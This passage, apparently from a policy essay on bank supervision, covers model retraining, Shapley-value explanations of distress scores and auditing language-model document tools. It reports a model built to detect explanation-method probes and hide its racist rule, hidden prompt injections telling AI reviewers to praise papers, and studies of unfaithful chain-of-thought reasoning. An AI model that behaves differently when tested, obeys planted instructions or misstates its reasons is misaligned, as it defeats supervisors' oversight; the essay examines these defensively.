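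These rulings do not prevent a supervisor from starting with a computed score, but they make it risky to apply the score without checking whether it fits the bank, or to allow adjustments on paper that the supervisor's staff never consider. Even the ECB's limits on judgement could cause difficulty in rare cases. If the evidence clearly supported improving a score by two grades and the method allowed only one, the supervisor would need another way to take the evidence into account.

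### When the model changes and the bank does not

Supervisors also need to treat banks consistently over time. Suppose a model estimated Aldermere's chance of failure at 4% last year and 6% this year. The supervisor watches banks above 5% more closely, so Aldermere now faces extra inspections, and its managers ask what they did wrong.

Aldermere may have done nothing wrong. Between the two scores, the supervisor retrained the model on new data that included a slump in commercial property. Staff can measure the effect of retraining by running the old model on Aldermere's new figures. If the result is 4.3%, changes at the bank account for 0.3 points of the 2-point increase and retraining for the other 1.7. An explanation based only on Aldermere's figures would then leave out the retraining, which caused most of the increase.

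The new score may still be right. If property loans have become riskier, the supervisor should take that into account, and Buch points out that applying the same rules in a changing economy can have unintended results. But raising the weight of property loans is a change of policy for every bank that makes them. The US Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox* (2009), a broadcasting case, that an agency may change its policy if it shows that it is aware of the change and gives good reasons for it. A supervisor that retrains its model automatically might not notice that it has changed its policy.

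Other changes have no good reason behind them. Many models can fit the same data with nearly the same accuracy, and small accidents in training may determine which one the designers get. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Marx, Calmon and Ustun compared such models using data on whether American defendants reoffended. A model 1% less accurate than the best one gave a conflicting prediction for more than 17% of the people.

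A supervisor can test for this by training its model twenty times on slightly different samples of the same data. If Aldermere's score is above 5% in all twenty versions, the result is fairly robust. If it is above 5% in eleven and below in nine, the extra inspections depend largely on which sample the model was trained on, and an official should look at the bank before ordering them. Language models can give different answers to the same question even without retraining.

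Before switching to a retrained model, staff can run the old and new versions side by side and count how many banks would cross a threshold. They should keep the old version, because without it they can't tell later whether a score changed because of the model or the bank, or defend an earlier decision in court. They should also switch for all banks at the same point in the yearly cycle. Otherwise, a bank reviewed in March and an identical one reviewed in October could get different scores.

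Phasing in large changes would avoid sudden jumps, a familiar problem with the capital buffers the Federal Reserve sets for large American banks. But a bank that really has become riskier would go longer with too little capital.

Even if a supervisor never changes its model, it may end up comparing banks using assessments made at different times. Since its recent reforms, the ECB has assessed every bank's core risks each year but examined some topics in depth only every few years, and more often at large and complex banks. This saves work, but one bank's score may rest on a recent review of its property loans while a competitor's rests on a review from before a property slump.

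### Does automation serve equal treatment?

The case for automation is strongest when an authority makes many similar decisions. Sales (2023), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, argues in *Information Law and Automated Governance* that automation can promote the rule of law by removing caprice. No official can compare a new case with every earlier one, and people may act on a whim without realising it. A program applies the same rules each time. Sales also notes that a well-designed program can record how it reached each result.

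The American evidence supports Sales's point about caprice. If a formula set the ratings, a bank's rating would not depend on which examiner visited. But Sales also warns that programs can be too rigid for the facts of individual cases, and that their mistakes can be systematic.

His example is Australia's "robo-debt" scheme, which looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It took income figures from the tax authority and averaged them over time. A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose her job and properly claim benefits. Averaging would make it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while she was on benefits, so the program would calculate that she owed money. It would make the same mistake for everyone with irregular earnings. The scheme led to a class action and a public inquiry.

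The program was consistent in that it applied one rule to everyone, but it conflicted with the law, which based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight.

A financial supervisor could make the same kind of error. Suppose ten teams and one formula each misjudge 10% of banks. The teams' mistakes are scattered, and under a system like the American one, a bank that is assigned a harsh examiner this year will probably get a different one next time. The formula's mistakes may fall on the same banks every year, such as those with the state-guaranteed property loans that Aldermere's formula ignores. If the formula overstates property risk at all banks, they may all cut property lending at once.

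On the other hand, a shared error is easier to correct once someone has found it. The supervisor can add the missing input and fix every bank's score on the same day, but it can't retrain thousands of examiners that quickly. Finding the error is difficult because the banks it affects all get the same treatment, so comparing their scores reveals nothing unusual.

The evidence on accuracy doesn't favour using a formula alone. *Noisy Experts?* finds that examiners' ratings predicted problems at banks better than a simple formula based on the accounts. The revised version, *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues), also finds that machine-learning models did better than examiners at narrow forecasts but did not reproduce the examiners' overall assessments.

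Both versions favour moderate limits on judgement. Examiners who departed furthest from the predicted ratings were no better at foreseeing trouble. Combining the component ratings with more uniform weights also gave better forecasts than the examiners' own overall ratings. Repullo thinks the finding about individual examiners is too strong, because the difference was only marginally statistically significant. He also doubts that anyone can fully separate useful private information from noise, since such information is itself unreliable.

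Another objection, from Repullo and Buch, is that some unpredictability may be useful. Banks in states with less predictable examiners held more capital and lent more cautiously. But a supervisor that wants banks to hold more capital can require that openly and give reasons. Getting the same result through unpredictable ratings puts the burden on whichever banks are assigned the harshest examiners.

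Constrained judgement also helps a supervisor find errors that a formula repeats, provided that staff record why they changed each score. If fifteen banks have state-guaranteed property loans and twelve of their supervisory teams independently lower the computed score for that reason, the formula is probably missing an input. The extra weight that ECB teams give to credit risk could also point to a gap in the formula. Bobeică and Oprică see an advantage in handling such concerns through judgement, because the ECB can then revise its method less often. But if most teams make the same correction every year, building it into the anchor score would also help the banks whose teams forget to make it.

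## Explaining the output of a predictive model

Staff need to know which inputs produced a computed score before they can correct it or defend it to a bank. With an interpretable model, they can read this from the formula. With a black box, they need a second method to explain the score, and that method can mislead even when the model predicts well.

### Models that staff can read

The simplest early-warning model is a scorecard, which adds a fixed number of points for each weakness in a bank's figures. Logistic regression, the traditional method, is similar, except that each weakness multiplies the odds of distress. Malikkidou and Strohbach write it as

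log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ

where p is the chance of distress, each X is an input such as a capital ratio, each β is that input's weight, and α sets the starting level.

A bank can check the formula's results with a calculator. Suppose a bank with no weaknesses has a 2% chance of distress within a year, or odds of 2 to 98. Weak capital multiplies the odds by 3.13, which raises the chance to 6%. Weak funding, meaning heavy reliance on short-term borrowing, multiplies the odds by 2.58, which raises the chance to 5%. If the bank has both weaknesses, the formula multiplies the odds by both numbers, and the chance rises to about 14%.

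Even a readable model can be hard to understand. Malikkidou and Strohbach used 33 inputs. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, cites research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules at once.

Malikkidou and Strohbach got better predictions from a random forest, which they tried with 100, 250 and 500 trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a bank, such as whether its equity is below 6% of its assets, and the forest combines the trees' results by vote. An official can follow one tree from the first test to the last, but can't derive a reason from 500 trees with different tests. Neural networks, which pass the inputs through layers of connected calculations, are no easier to follow. Analysts have to explain both kinds of model after the fact, by studying how the output changes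 with the inputs.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Suppose Aldermere's supervisor uses a forest whose estimates are almost the same as the regression's: 2% for a bank with no weakness, 6% with weak capital alone, 5% with weak funding alone and 15% with both. Aldermere has both weaknesses, so its estimate is 13 percentage points higher than that of a bank with neither. How many of those points come from capital?

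The contribution of each weakness depends on which one the analyst adds first. Weak capital raises the estimate by 4 percentage points for an otherwise sound bank (from 2% to 6%), but by 10 points for a bank that already has weak funding (from 5% to 15%). The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is the average of these two increases, so it is 7 points for weak capital. Weak funding adds 3 points if it comes first and 9 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 6 points. The two values add up to 13 points, the difference between the estimates for a sound bank and for one with both weaknesses.

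With more inputs, the analyst averages over every possible order, as *Machine Learning for Zombie Hunting* (2023), a study of failing companies, explains. Aldasoro and colleagues give the general formula:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the credit for input i, and N is the set of all inputs. The sum runs over every group S of inputs without i, including the empty group. |S| and |N| are the numbers of inputs in S and N, and f(S) is the model's prediction from the inputs in S alone. The first bracket is the share of orderings of all the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in the prediction when i is added to S.

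Aldermere's model has only two inputs, so each bracketed share is one half:

capital = ½ × (6 − 2) + ½ × (15 − 5) = 7

funding = ½ × (5 − 2) + ½ × (15 − 6) = 6

With 33 inputs, there are over 4 billion groups to consider for each input. The SHAP software therefore uses shortcuts, but it can still calculate exact values for forests and other tree-based models.

The 7 points attributed to capital don't show how far the estimate would fall if Aldermere repaired its capital. It would fall by 10 points, from 15% to 5%.

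### What would have kept Aldermere below the threshold

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Suppose the supervisor reviews every bank with an estimate above 10%. The model treats capital as weak if a bank holds less than 1 percentage point above its requirements and recommendations, and Aldermere holds 0.8. It treats funding as weak if short-term borrowing exceeds 25% of the total, and Aldermere's share is 31%.

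With another €16 million of capital (0.2% of its risk-weighted assets), Aldermere's estimate would have been 5%. With short-term borrowing at 25%, the estimate would have been 6%. Either change would have prevented the alert. The model can't determine which change is smaller, because there is no natural way to convert euros of capital into percentage points of borrowing. The designers have to choose a conversion rate, or the supervisor can give the bank both options.

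Some changes to a model's inputs are useless as advice because the bank cannot make them. The inputs to Malikkidou and Strohbach's model, for example, include inflation and the home country's government debt, which no bank can lower. Analysts should therefore search only for changes to inputs that the bank controls. The supervisor should also write that the output "would have been" different, not that it "will be", because the model may have changed by next year.

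### What an attribution depends on

Analysts can give the same bank different Shapley values from the same model because the values depend on several choices, including the baseline, which is the bank or group of banks used for comparison. The example compared Aldermere with a bank that had no weaknesses. A rival whose capital is also weak has an estimate of 6%, so comparing Aldermere with that rival leaves only 9 points to explain, all attributed to funding and none to capital. Both attributions are correct, but a reader who doesn't know the baseline could conclude from the second that Aldermere's capital is fine.

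Overlapping inputs cause another problem. Suppose the designers add a second capital measure, the leverage ratio, which is weak at exactly the same banks as the first. The forest treats a bank as poorly capitalised if either measure is weak, so no estimate changes. But each capital measure now receives 3 points and funding receives 7, so funding becomes the leading reason even though neither Aldermere nor its estimate has changed.

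Analysts can avoid this by treating both capital measures as one group, which restores the original 7 and 6. *Machine Learning for Zombie Hunting* also reports values for groups of inputs. The same problem can arise with Malikkidou and Strohbach's inputs, which include the average interest paid on deposits as a level, a quarterly change and a yearly change. A ranking of single inputs may therefore understate the importance of deposit costs.

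Most models can't run with an input missing, so the analyst must also decide what to put in its place. One approach uses values from other banks, whether or not they fit Aldermere's remaining figures. This can produce banks that could not exist, such as one with a weak capital ratio and a very strong leverage ratio. The other approach uses only values that usually occur alongside the remaining figures. It can attribute part of the output to an input the model never uses, because that input moves together with one it does use. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain that the two approaches agree only if the inputs are independent, which a bank's accounting ratios rarely are. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that they can disagree even about an input with a straight-line effect. The first approach is usually safer for a supervisor that wants a faithful explanation,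 because it attributes nothing to inputs the model doesn't use.

The explanation also depends on what the designers choose to predict. In Malikkidou and Strohbach's model, the three most influential inputs each had a Shapley value of about 8% or more. When they used a looser definition of distress, no input stood out, and the ten most influential all had values between 3.4% and 4.9%.

An attribution describes how the model uses its inputs, not what caused a bank's troubles. Sarpong and Commey note that most methods measure associations, and that the assumptions needed to treat these as causes rarely hold. In Malikkidou and Strohbach's forest, the interest paid on deposits is one of the strongest predictors. A bank may pay high rates because customers already distrust it. If it cut its rates to improve its score, depositors might leave faster.

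### How far the techniques can be trusted

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list the known faults of these techniques. An explanation may misrepresent what the model did. A small change in the inputs may produce a very different explanation, and an explanation that holds for some cases may fail for a wider group. There is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete, and a misleading one can look plausible. The paper covers models used by banks and insurers, and it reviews earlier research rather than running new tests. But supervisors use the same techniques, so the same faults apply to their explanations.

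Some methods give different explanations even for a model as simple as the one in the Aldermere example. LIME, the best-known alternative to SHAP, makes many slight changes to a case and fits a simple formula to the results. If it gives most weight to banks close to Aldermere, it will attribute about 10 points to capital and about 9 to funding, because those are the drops from repairing each one alone. SHAP attributes 7 and 6. Both methods rank capital above funding here, but with more inputs the rankings often differ. Sarpong and Commey describe an earlier experiment by Krishna and colleagues with six methods and four tasks. The typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical ranking.

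Changing the model can also change the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) used one method to explain models that made the same predictions on 24 data sets. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between the explanations was below 0.5. Explanations mostly agreed between models of the same type, but often disagreed between tree-based and linear models. In a linear model, an input's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, so it can't reflect combinations of weaknesses as a forest's Shapley values can.

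Despite this result, each explanation may have been faithful to its own model, because models that gave the same yes-or-no answers could still have differed in how they would respond to other figures. But the result does mean that a supervisor can't treat an explanation as a fact about the bank. If the supervisor replaced a regression with a forest that flagged exactly the same banks, many of those banks could receive different reasons. Thackshanaramana argues that counterfactual advice would change as well, but doesn't test this.

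Malikkidou and Strohbach's results for bank data support the same conclusion, although their models did not make identical predictions. Only two of the forest's ten most influential inputs, equity as a share of total assets and interest income from households, were also in the top ten of every other model.

A designer can also deliberately build a model that misleads explanation methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model that judged defendants only by race. LIME and SHAP both test a model on artificially altered records. The model could detect these records, so it applied a harmless rule to them and the racist rule to real defendants. LIME then stopped identifying race as the main reason. SHAP was harder to manipulate but often failed too. According to Sarpong and Commey, it is well documented that manipulation can produce almost any attribution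 while barely changing the prediction.

A supervisor has little reason to build such a model, although it may buy one from a vendor whose code it can't inspect. A more likely danger is that staff decide on an add-on first, then try several methods and baselines and use the explanation that best supports their letter. Each explanation could be accurate, but the bank would get a selective account. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend using several methods for complex models, which helps reveal disagreement but also gives staff more explanations to choose from. The supervisor should therefore fix and record the method, baseline and grouping of inputs before it scores any bank. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices.

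Staff can also test the explanations. They can apply the explanation method to a formula whose answer they already know, such as the three-part formula for Aldermere's add-on, or change a bank's figures by a rounding error and see whether the leading reason changes. They can also scramble the model's internal settings and run the method again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't have depended on what the model learned. Finally, they can change the input that the explanation credits most and check whether the output changes. These tests can reveal a bad explanation, but an explanation that passes them may still be wrong. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers who used the same benchmarks disagreed about which method was the most faithful.

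Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let a bank use a complex model that falls somewhat short of explainability standards if the model performs much better than a simple one and the bank adds safeguards. A supervisor has less room for this compromise because it must give the bank reasons for its decisions, however accurate its model is.

### Explanations that central banks have published

The Bank of England has published several examples of such explanations. Suss and Treitel (2019), in *Predicting bank distress in the UK with machine learning*, found that a random forest best predicted British supervisors' "high risk" scores. Suss and Treitel (2020) later explained on the Bank's staff blog that they used Shapley values to divide the difference between one bank's prediction and the average prediction among the model's inputs. Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues, in *Credit growth, the yield curve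 and financial crisis prediction*, applied the same method to predictions of financial crises in 17 countries between 1870 and 2016. Bracke, Datta and colleagues explained a model of mortgage defaults by studying only its inputs and outputs. A supervisor could explain a vendor's model the same way if the vendor let it run the model on altered inputs.

Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS used Shapley values to explain forecasts of severe stress in American markets. For money markets, the most important input was their own current state, which suggests that stress in these markets is self-reinforcing. The researchers urge caution about their explanation for US government bonds, where the random forest predicted less well. Supervisors should apply the same caution to models of banks, because even a faithful explanation is of little use if the prediction is unreliable.

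Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets*, built the explanation into the neural network for currency markets that signalled the banking turmoil of March 2023. Every day the network assigns a weight to each of more than a hundred inputs, and the weights add up to one. It then rescales the weights so that the largest equals one and multiplies each input by its rescaled weight. Analysts can see from the weights which inputs could affect the forecast most on that day.

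In a shorter policy brief, Aquilina and colleagues overstate the case when they write that the weights make the model's reasoning explicit. In their own results, many weights changed considerably before mid-2022 while the forecast stayed fairly stable. A weight limits how much an input can matter but doesn't measure how much it did. For example, an input at its average level enters the network as zero and remains zero whatever its weight. The weights also don't explain the calculations that follow, which are still those of a neural network.

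The team then used the weights to direct a news search. They gave a language model financial news from early July 2023, told it which inputs had high weights, and asked what supervisors should watch. The first of its three suggestions was disagreement over Federal Reserve policy, which proved relevant to the turmoil in US government bonds that October. The brief describes this step as automated, but Gelos said in November 2025 that staff still did it by hand. The search gave supervisors a lead to investigate but did not explain the forecast, because the language model processed the news and did not examine the network.

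All of these publications explain models to economists and supervisors, but a bank would need something more specific. Malikkidou and Strohbach, for example, averaged the size of each input's Shapley value over all banks, ignoring whether the input raised or lowered the estimate. Designers can use these averages to check the model, but they can't be used to explain to Aldermere why its own estimate is 15%.

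### Writing for the inspector, the decision-maker and the bank

The right explanation depends on what its reader has to do. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that most existing requirements for banks' models don't distinguish between audiences, although developers and supervisors need more technical detail than customers.

An inspector needs to know what to investigate. A useful note on Aldermere might read: "The model estimates a 15% chance of distress, against 2% for a bank without these weaknesses. Capital is 0.8 percentage points above requirements, and short-term borrowing is 31% of funding. Either weakness alone would give a 5% or 6% chance, so the combination matters most. Find out why the borrowing rose and how quickly lenders could withdraw it." A person adds the last sentence, because the model has no information about why Aldermere borrowed the money.

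The decision-maker also needs to know how far to trust the estimate, since a stated probability such as 15% may be wrong. Malikkidou and Strohbach randomly removed records of sound banks from their training data so that distress would be less rare. This raised the share of distress cases the forest caught in their main test from 40% to 88%, but it made the forest's probabilities less accurate, because a model trained this way tends to overstate the risk. Staff should compare the figure with what happened to banks that had similar scores before anyone uses it in a decision.

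The note to the decision-maker could then read: "About one in seven banks with similar scores later fell into distress. Nineteen of twenty retrained versions of the model also put Aldermere above the threshold. Capital and funding both matter, but which ranks first depends on the method, so the measure should not rest on that ranking. Inspectors have confirmed both weaknesses."

The **bank** needs facts it can check and a change it could have made: "Our model estimated your chance of distress at 15%, above the 10% at which we review a bank. Your capital was 0.8 points above requirements and recommendations, and the model treats less than 1 point as weak. Short-term borrowing was 31% of your funding, and the model treats more than 25% as weak. The estimate would have been 5% with stronger capital, or 6% with less short-term borrowing." If Aldermere's true share of short-term borrowing is 24%,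 the bank can show from this explanation alone that it should not have triggered the alert.

The paragraph deliberately leaves out the Shapley values because a bank told that capital contributed 7 points would probably expect to reach 8% by fixing it, when the correct figure is 5%. Shapley values are more useful when a model has dozens of inputs and staff must choose which to mention. Even then, staff should check how much of the result those inputs account for. If the three largest account for only 6 of 13 points, a letter that gives them as the reasons for the alert leaves out more than half of the explanation.

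Such a paragraph explains only the alert. If the supervisor then imposes an add-on, the letter also needs the legal grounds, the method for setting the amount and the inspectors' findings. Suppose the inspectors discover that Aldermere took out the short-term loans to finance property developers who can't repay. That finding may justify the add-on better than anything in the model, and the letter should attribute it to the inspectors, because the model's data included nothing about the developers.

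## Checking and explaining what a language model finds in documents

Inspectors often learn from credit files, committee minutes and emails that borrowers can't repay. A model based on ratios uses none of these documents. A bank like Aldermere may hand over thousands of pages before an inspection, and supervisors have begun to search them with language models. Attribution methods are of little help with a paragraph of prose, but staff can open the document and check whether it supports the finding, which they can't do with a computed score.

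### From 4,000 pages to one finding

Most of these tools extract the text of Aldermere's documents, translate it if necessary and cut it into passages. They convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When an inspector asks who must approve repeated extensions of a loan, the tool converts the question too and retrieves, say, the ten passages that match it best. A language model then uses the question and these passages to generate an answer, repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next, as the BIS explains. The tool cites the document and page number for each statement.

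Suppose the model answers that the credit committee must approve any third extension, and cites page 12 of the credit policy. Page 12 does contain that rule, but an appendix exempts property developers who have banked with Aldermere for ten years. The appendix ranked fourteenth in the search, so the model never received it, and its answer is wrong about the loans that matter most. Retrieving more passages makes such errors less likely, although a model can also overlook a sentence in text it did receive.

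### The tools at the ECB and FINMA

The ECB's main tool for text is Athena. Inspectors choose the documents and enter a list of questions, and Athena generates answers with exact sources (Hoppe, 2025, *Benefits from advanced technology infrastructure in supervision*). It also translates documents, because banks often submit them in their national language. According to the ECB's annual report on supervision, published in March 2026, the ECB has upgraded Athena with large language models and already offers AI assistants for document reviews and data queries. In September, the programme of the ECB's *Supervision Innovators Conference 2026* (2026) included a session on Athena assistants as "purpose-built agents for every supervisory task". If such agents carry out several steps on their own, it will be harder to trace a finding to one question and one passage.

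Agora puts the ECB's supervisory data in one place and lets staff ask questions about it in ordinary language. If the tool shows the database query it ran, staff can check its figures more easily than they could check a summary of a document. Anyone can rerun a saved query on the same data and get the same number. An expert can also see whether a query for "bad loans" left out loans whose terms the bank had eased.

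Heimdall translates the questionnaires that banks submit for fit-and-proper assessments into English and flags possible problems against set criteria. When the ECB launched it in 2022, Malay Mail (2022) reported that it read documents using predefined rules, which in principle lets staff trace an alert to a rule. Staff can also search past assessments, for example to see how they treated candidates with a record like Maria Keller's. Hoppe writes that Heimdall has ensured consistent decisions and helped to cut the processing time from 109 days in 2023 to 97 in 2024. The article gives no measure of consistency, and faster processing does not necessarily make decisions more consistent.

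FINMA's desk-review prototype suggests passages for inspectors to examine before a visit. Amstad explains that one model proposes anomalies and a second, independent model checks each one against the text. Only suggestions that pass reach the supervisor, who decides what to do with them.

Suppose Aldermere's documents contain 20 real problems. The first model proposes 17 of them, along with 8 false ones. The second model rejects 7 of the false suggestions and, by mistake, 1 real one. The inspector receives 17 suggestions, of which 16 are right, compared with 17 out of 25 without the check. But four real problems are missing. The second model could not have found three of these, because it checks only what the first model proposes.

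FINMA trained the tool on patterns from many past inspections. The tool is therefore likely to miss the kinds of problems that FINMA's inspectors have tended to miss, just as a risk score based on inspection records would. Inspectors could estimate how much the tool misses by reading a random sample of the passages it did not flag.

### The ECB's internal rules

In his October 2025 speech *Artificial intelligence and supervision*, Pedro Machado, one of the ECB's representatives on its Supervisory Board, described how the ECB governs its own AI (Machado, 2025). He said every AI use case must undergo an internal assessment of operational risk before staff may build even a prototype. The ECB grounds its tools in authoritative sources so that the evidence is always "one click away". Human judgement must remain central to any material output that affects banks. Compliance staff are supposed to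 turn these principles into clear accountability, proportionate controls and traceability from data to decision.

Most of the ECB's tools search, classify, translate or assist with analysis, so Machado does not place them in the highest risk categories of the EU's AI Act. The ECB is nonetheless aligning its practices and vendor arrangements with the Act.

Machado also calls explainability "not optional". When a tool flags a risk or drafts part of a letter, he wants its reasoning to be "at our fingertips". Providing that reasoning is much harder than linking to the evidence, and current language models may not be able to do it.

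### Why a source is not an explanation

Suppose the tool flags minutes in which Aldermere's board waived its own limit on property lending, and the inspector reads the minutes and confirms this. The minutes may then be all the supervisor needs to establish the fact in its statement of reasons. The bank can dispute what the minutes mean, and a judge can read them, without knowing how the tool found the passage.

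However, an inspector cannot tell from the source why the tool selected it. If a rival's board waived the same limit and the tool missed it, perhaps because of a poor translation or an unusual phrase in the rival's minutes, only Aldermere would have to answer for the waiver. Every citation in both files could still be accurate, so an inspector who checks only the citations would not notice the omission.

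Cited sources are also less conclusive when the finding is a judgement. The tool might report that Aldermere's board rarely challenges its managers and cite three meetings without disagreement, while the minutes of forty others record fierce arguments. To assess the finding, the inspector needs to know how the tool chose those three meetings or to read the other minutes.

Even a perfectly traced source shows only what the bank wrote. Machado warns that as banks increasingly use AI to draft what they send to supervisors, and supervisors increasingly use AI to review it, the real risks could stay hidden from both. The ECB's countermeasures are to sample raw data, compare the bank's account with independent indicators and question anything that looks too neat. At Aldermere, an inspector would compare the policy on loan extensions with the loans themselves.

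A document can also contain text intended to manipulate the model. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to give positive reviews. A bank could try the same thing, so the tool should treat everything in a submitted file as evidence and never as an instruction.

### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a supervisor could save this text as the explanation. Experiments suggest that the text would often not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

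In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint made the models switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so detail is not a reason for officials to trust an explanation.

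Similarly, if Aldermere's file includes a newspaper article calling the bank reckless, the model might flag the bank's governance because of the article but cite the board minutes as the reason.

Models can also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models to compare two things, then reversed the question. A model that answers yes to "Is A larger than B?" should answer no to "Is B larger than A?", but some models gave the same answer to both and produced a plausible argument each time. They found such contradictions in 13% of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 2.17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. A supervisor could run the same test by asking whether Aldermere's controls are weaker than a rival's, and then the reverse.

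Stated reasoning is more informative when the model can't do the task without it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used hints that took several steps to work out, and the written reasoning almost always showed that the model had used them. A supervisor might therefore learn more from the steps a model took to calculate a ratio from five tables than from its reasons for calling one paragraph suspicious. Vendors have since replaced the models in all three experiments, so these rates don't apply directly to tools in use now, and a supervisor would need to test its own tool.

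Staff can also investigate a finding without asking the model for reasons. They can remove the cited minutes and run the tool again. If the finding remains, either another passage supports it or the minutes did not produce it. They can also replace the bank's name, Aldermere, with an invented one throughout the file. If the finding repeatedly disappears when they rerun the tool, the model was probably relying on something it had learned about the bank elsewhere. These tests are slow, so they make most sense for findings that a decision depends on.

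### How often citations are accurate

A cited page may not support the statement it is cited for. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put over 200 legal questions to commercial research tools that retrieve documents before answering. Depending on the tool, 17% to 33% of the answers were false or wrongly claimed that a source supported them. In medicine, Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature Communications* that about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements were not supported by the sources it found on the web.

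A supervisor's tool may do better, because staff can restrict it to one bank's documents instead of a whole legal database or the web. But even if only 5% of citations are wrong, a draft letter with 40 citations will contain two wrong ones on average, and the chance that all 40 are right is only about 13%. Checking a sample of citations is therefore a reasonable way to monitor the tool, but it isn't enough to approve a letter.

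A citation can also be correct without being faithful, meaning that the passage supports the claim but the model did not rely on it (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, 2025). For example, a model may state that a bank was once fined because this was in its training data, and only then find a passage to cite. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. This does not matter to an inspector who only wants to establish whether there was a fine, but it is a serious problem if the authority treats citations as evidence of how the tool reaches its conclusions.

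### When two runs give different findings

Machado argues that AI can make supervision more consistent, because outcomes are likely to be more alike when the same question runs on the same data and staff can trace the output. This holds for a saved database query, but a language model may produce different findings from the same documents on different runs.

A language model can give different answers to the same request, partly because most models are designed to choose at random among likely next words. Staff can usually set the model to always choose the most likely word, but this doesn't remove all the variation. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times with this setting and got 80 different answers. The server processed requests in batches, and the batch size, which depended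 on how busy the server was, slightly changed how the calculations were rounded. After the researchers rewrote the software to prevent this, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Differences in wording are harmless if the findings stay the same. But suppose Aldermere's documents contain 20 problems and the tool finds each one in 90% of runs, independently of the others. Two runs agree on a particular problem if both find it or both miss it:

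0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The chance that the two lists agree on all 20 problems is 0.82²⁰, or about 2%. On average, they differ on between three and four. If Aldermere and a rival had identical documents, they could expect the same difference in treatment, even with a success rate of 90%.

Real findings are not fully independent. A tool that misses one passage about property loans may miss related ones in the same run. Complete agreement would then occur more than 2% of the time, but some runs would miss many findings.

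### Remedies and their limits

**Repeated runs** help average out random variation. The supervisor could run the tool several times and keep either the findings that appear in most runs or every finding that appears at least once. The following table assumes that each real problem appears in 90% of runs and each false finding in 10%.

| Rule | A real problem is listed | Two lists agree on all 20 real problems | The false finding is listed |
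|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 90% | 2% | 10% |
| At least two of three runs | 97% | 33% | 3% |
| At least three of five runs | 99% | 71% | 1% |
| Any of three runs | 99.9% | 96% | 27% |

Requiring a majority removes most false findings, but also real problems that the tool rarely finds. A problem that the tool finds in 30% of runs has only a 16% chance of reaching a majority in five runs. The last rule suits an early search, when an inspector can discard false leads, and a majority is better for findings that may go into a letter. Neither rule corrects an error that every run repeats, such as missing Aldermere's appendix because the search always ranks it fourteenth.

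**Fixed versions** keep the tool the same from one bank to the next. The authority has to freeze the language model, the instructions, the search software and the translation tool, because changing any of them can change the findings. However, freezing the tool also preserves its mistakes. When the authority updates the tool, it should take the same precautions as when it retrains a scoring model.

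Staff can measure the effect of an update by testing each new version of the tool on settled cases. They could assemble files from 100 completed inspections and count the problems the tool found, the problems it missed and the citations that did not support its findings. Even if the tool handled all 100 cases correctly, its true error rate could be as high as about 3%. Some apparent errors may be problems that the original inspectors missed, so someone has to reread the files when the tool and the old report disagree.

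Published penalty decisions are poor test cases because their outcomes may be in the model's training data. Tests on old files also can't show how the tool will handle a new kind of loan or documents that banks have written with AI.

### What to record

The General Court refused to consider reasons that the ECB first gave in court, so a supervisor has to record how it uses the tool at the time of use. A link to the cited page is not enough if staff later need to show what the model received or left out. For each finding that contributes to a decision, the supervisor should keep the following records.

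| Record | Why staff may need it later |
|---|---|
| The documents as submitted, with the extracted text and any translation | To separate an error by the bank from one introduced by the software |
| The question and the full instructions given to the model | To show whether staff asked about every bank in the same way |
| The passages retrieved, with their ranking | To find out whether the model received the relevant evidence |
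| The exact versions and settings of the models and search software | To repeat the analysis or compare it with another bank's |
| The output of every run, including suggestions that a second model rejected | To show whether staff kept only the result that suited them |
| The names of the officials involved, what they checked or changed, and why | To establish who made the decision and on what grounds |
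| The final letter, with each factual statement linked to its evidence | To defend the statement of reasons |

Suppose Aldermere sues eight months after the inspection and claims that the supervisor ignored the appendix on property developers. Staff can see from these records that the appendix was in the file but ranked too low to reach the model, and whether an inspector read it anyway. Without a record of the ranking, they could not tell a search error from a language model error.

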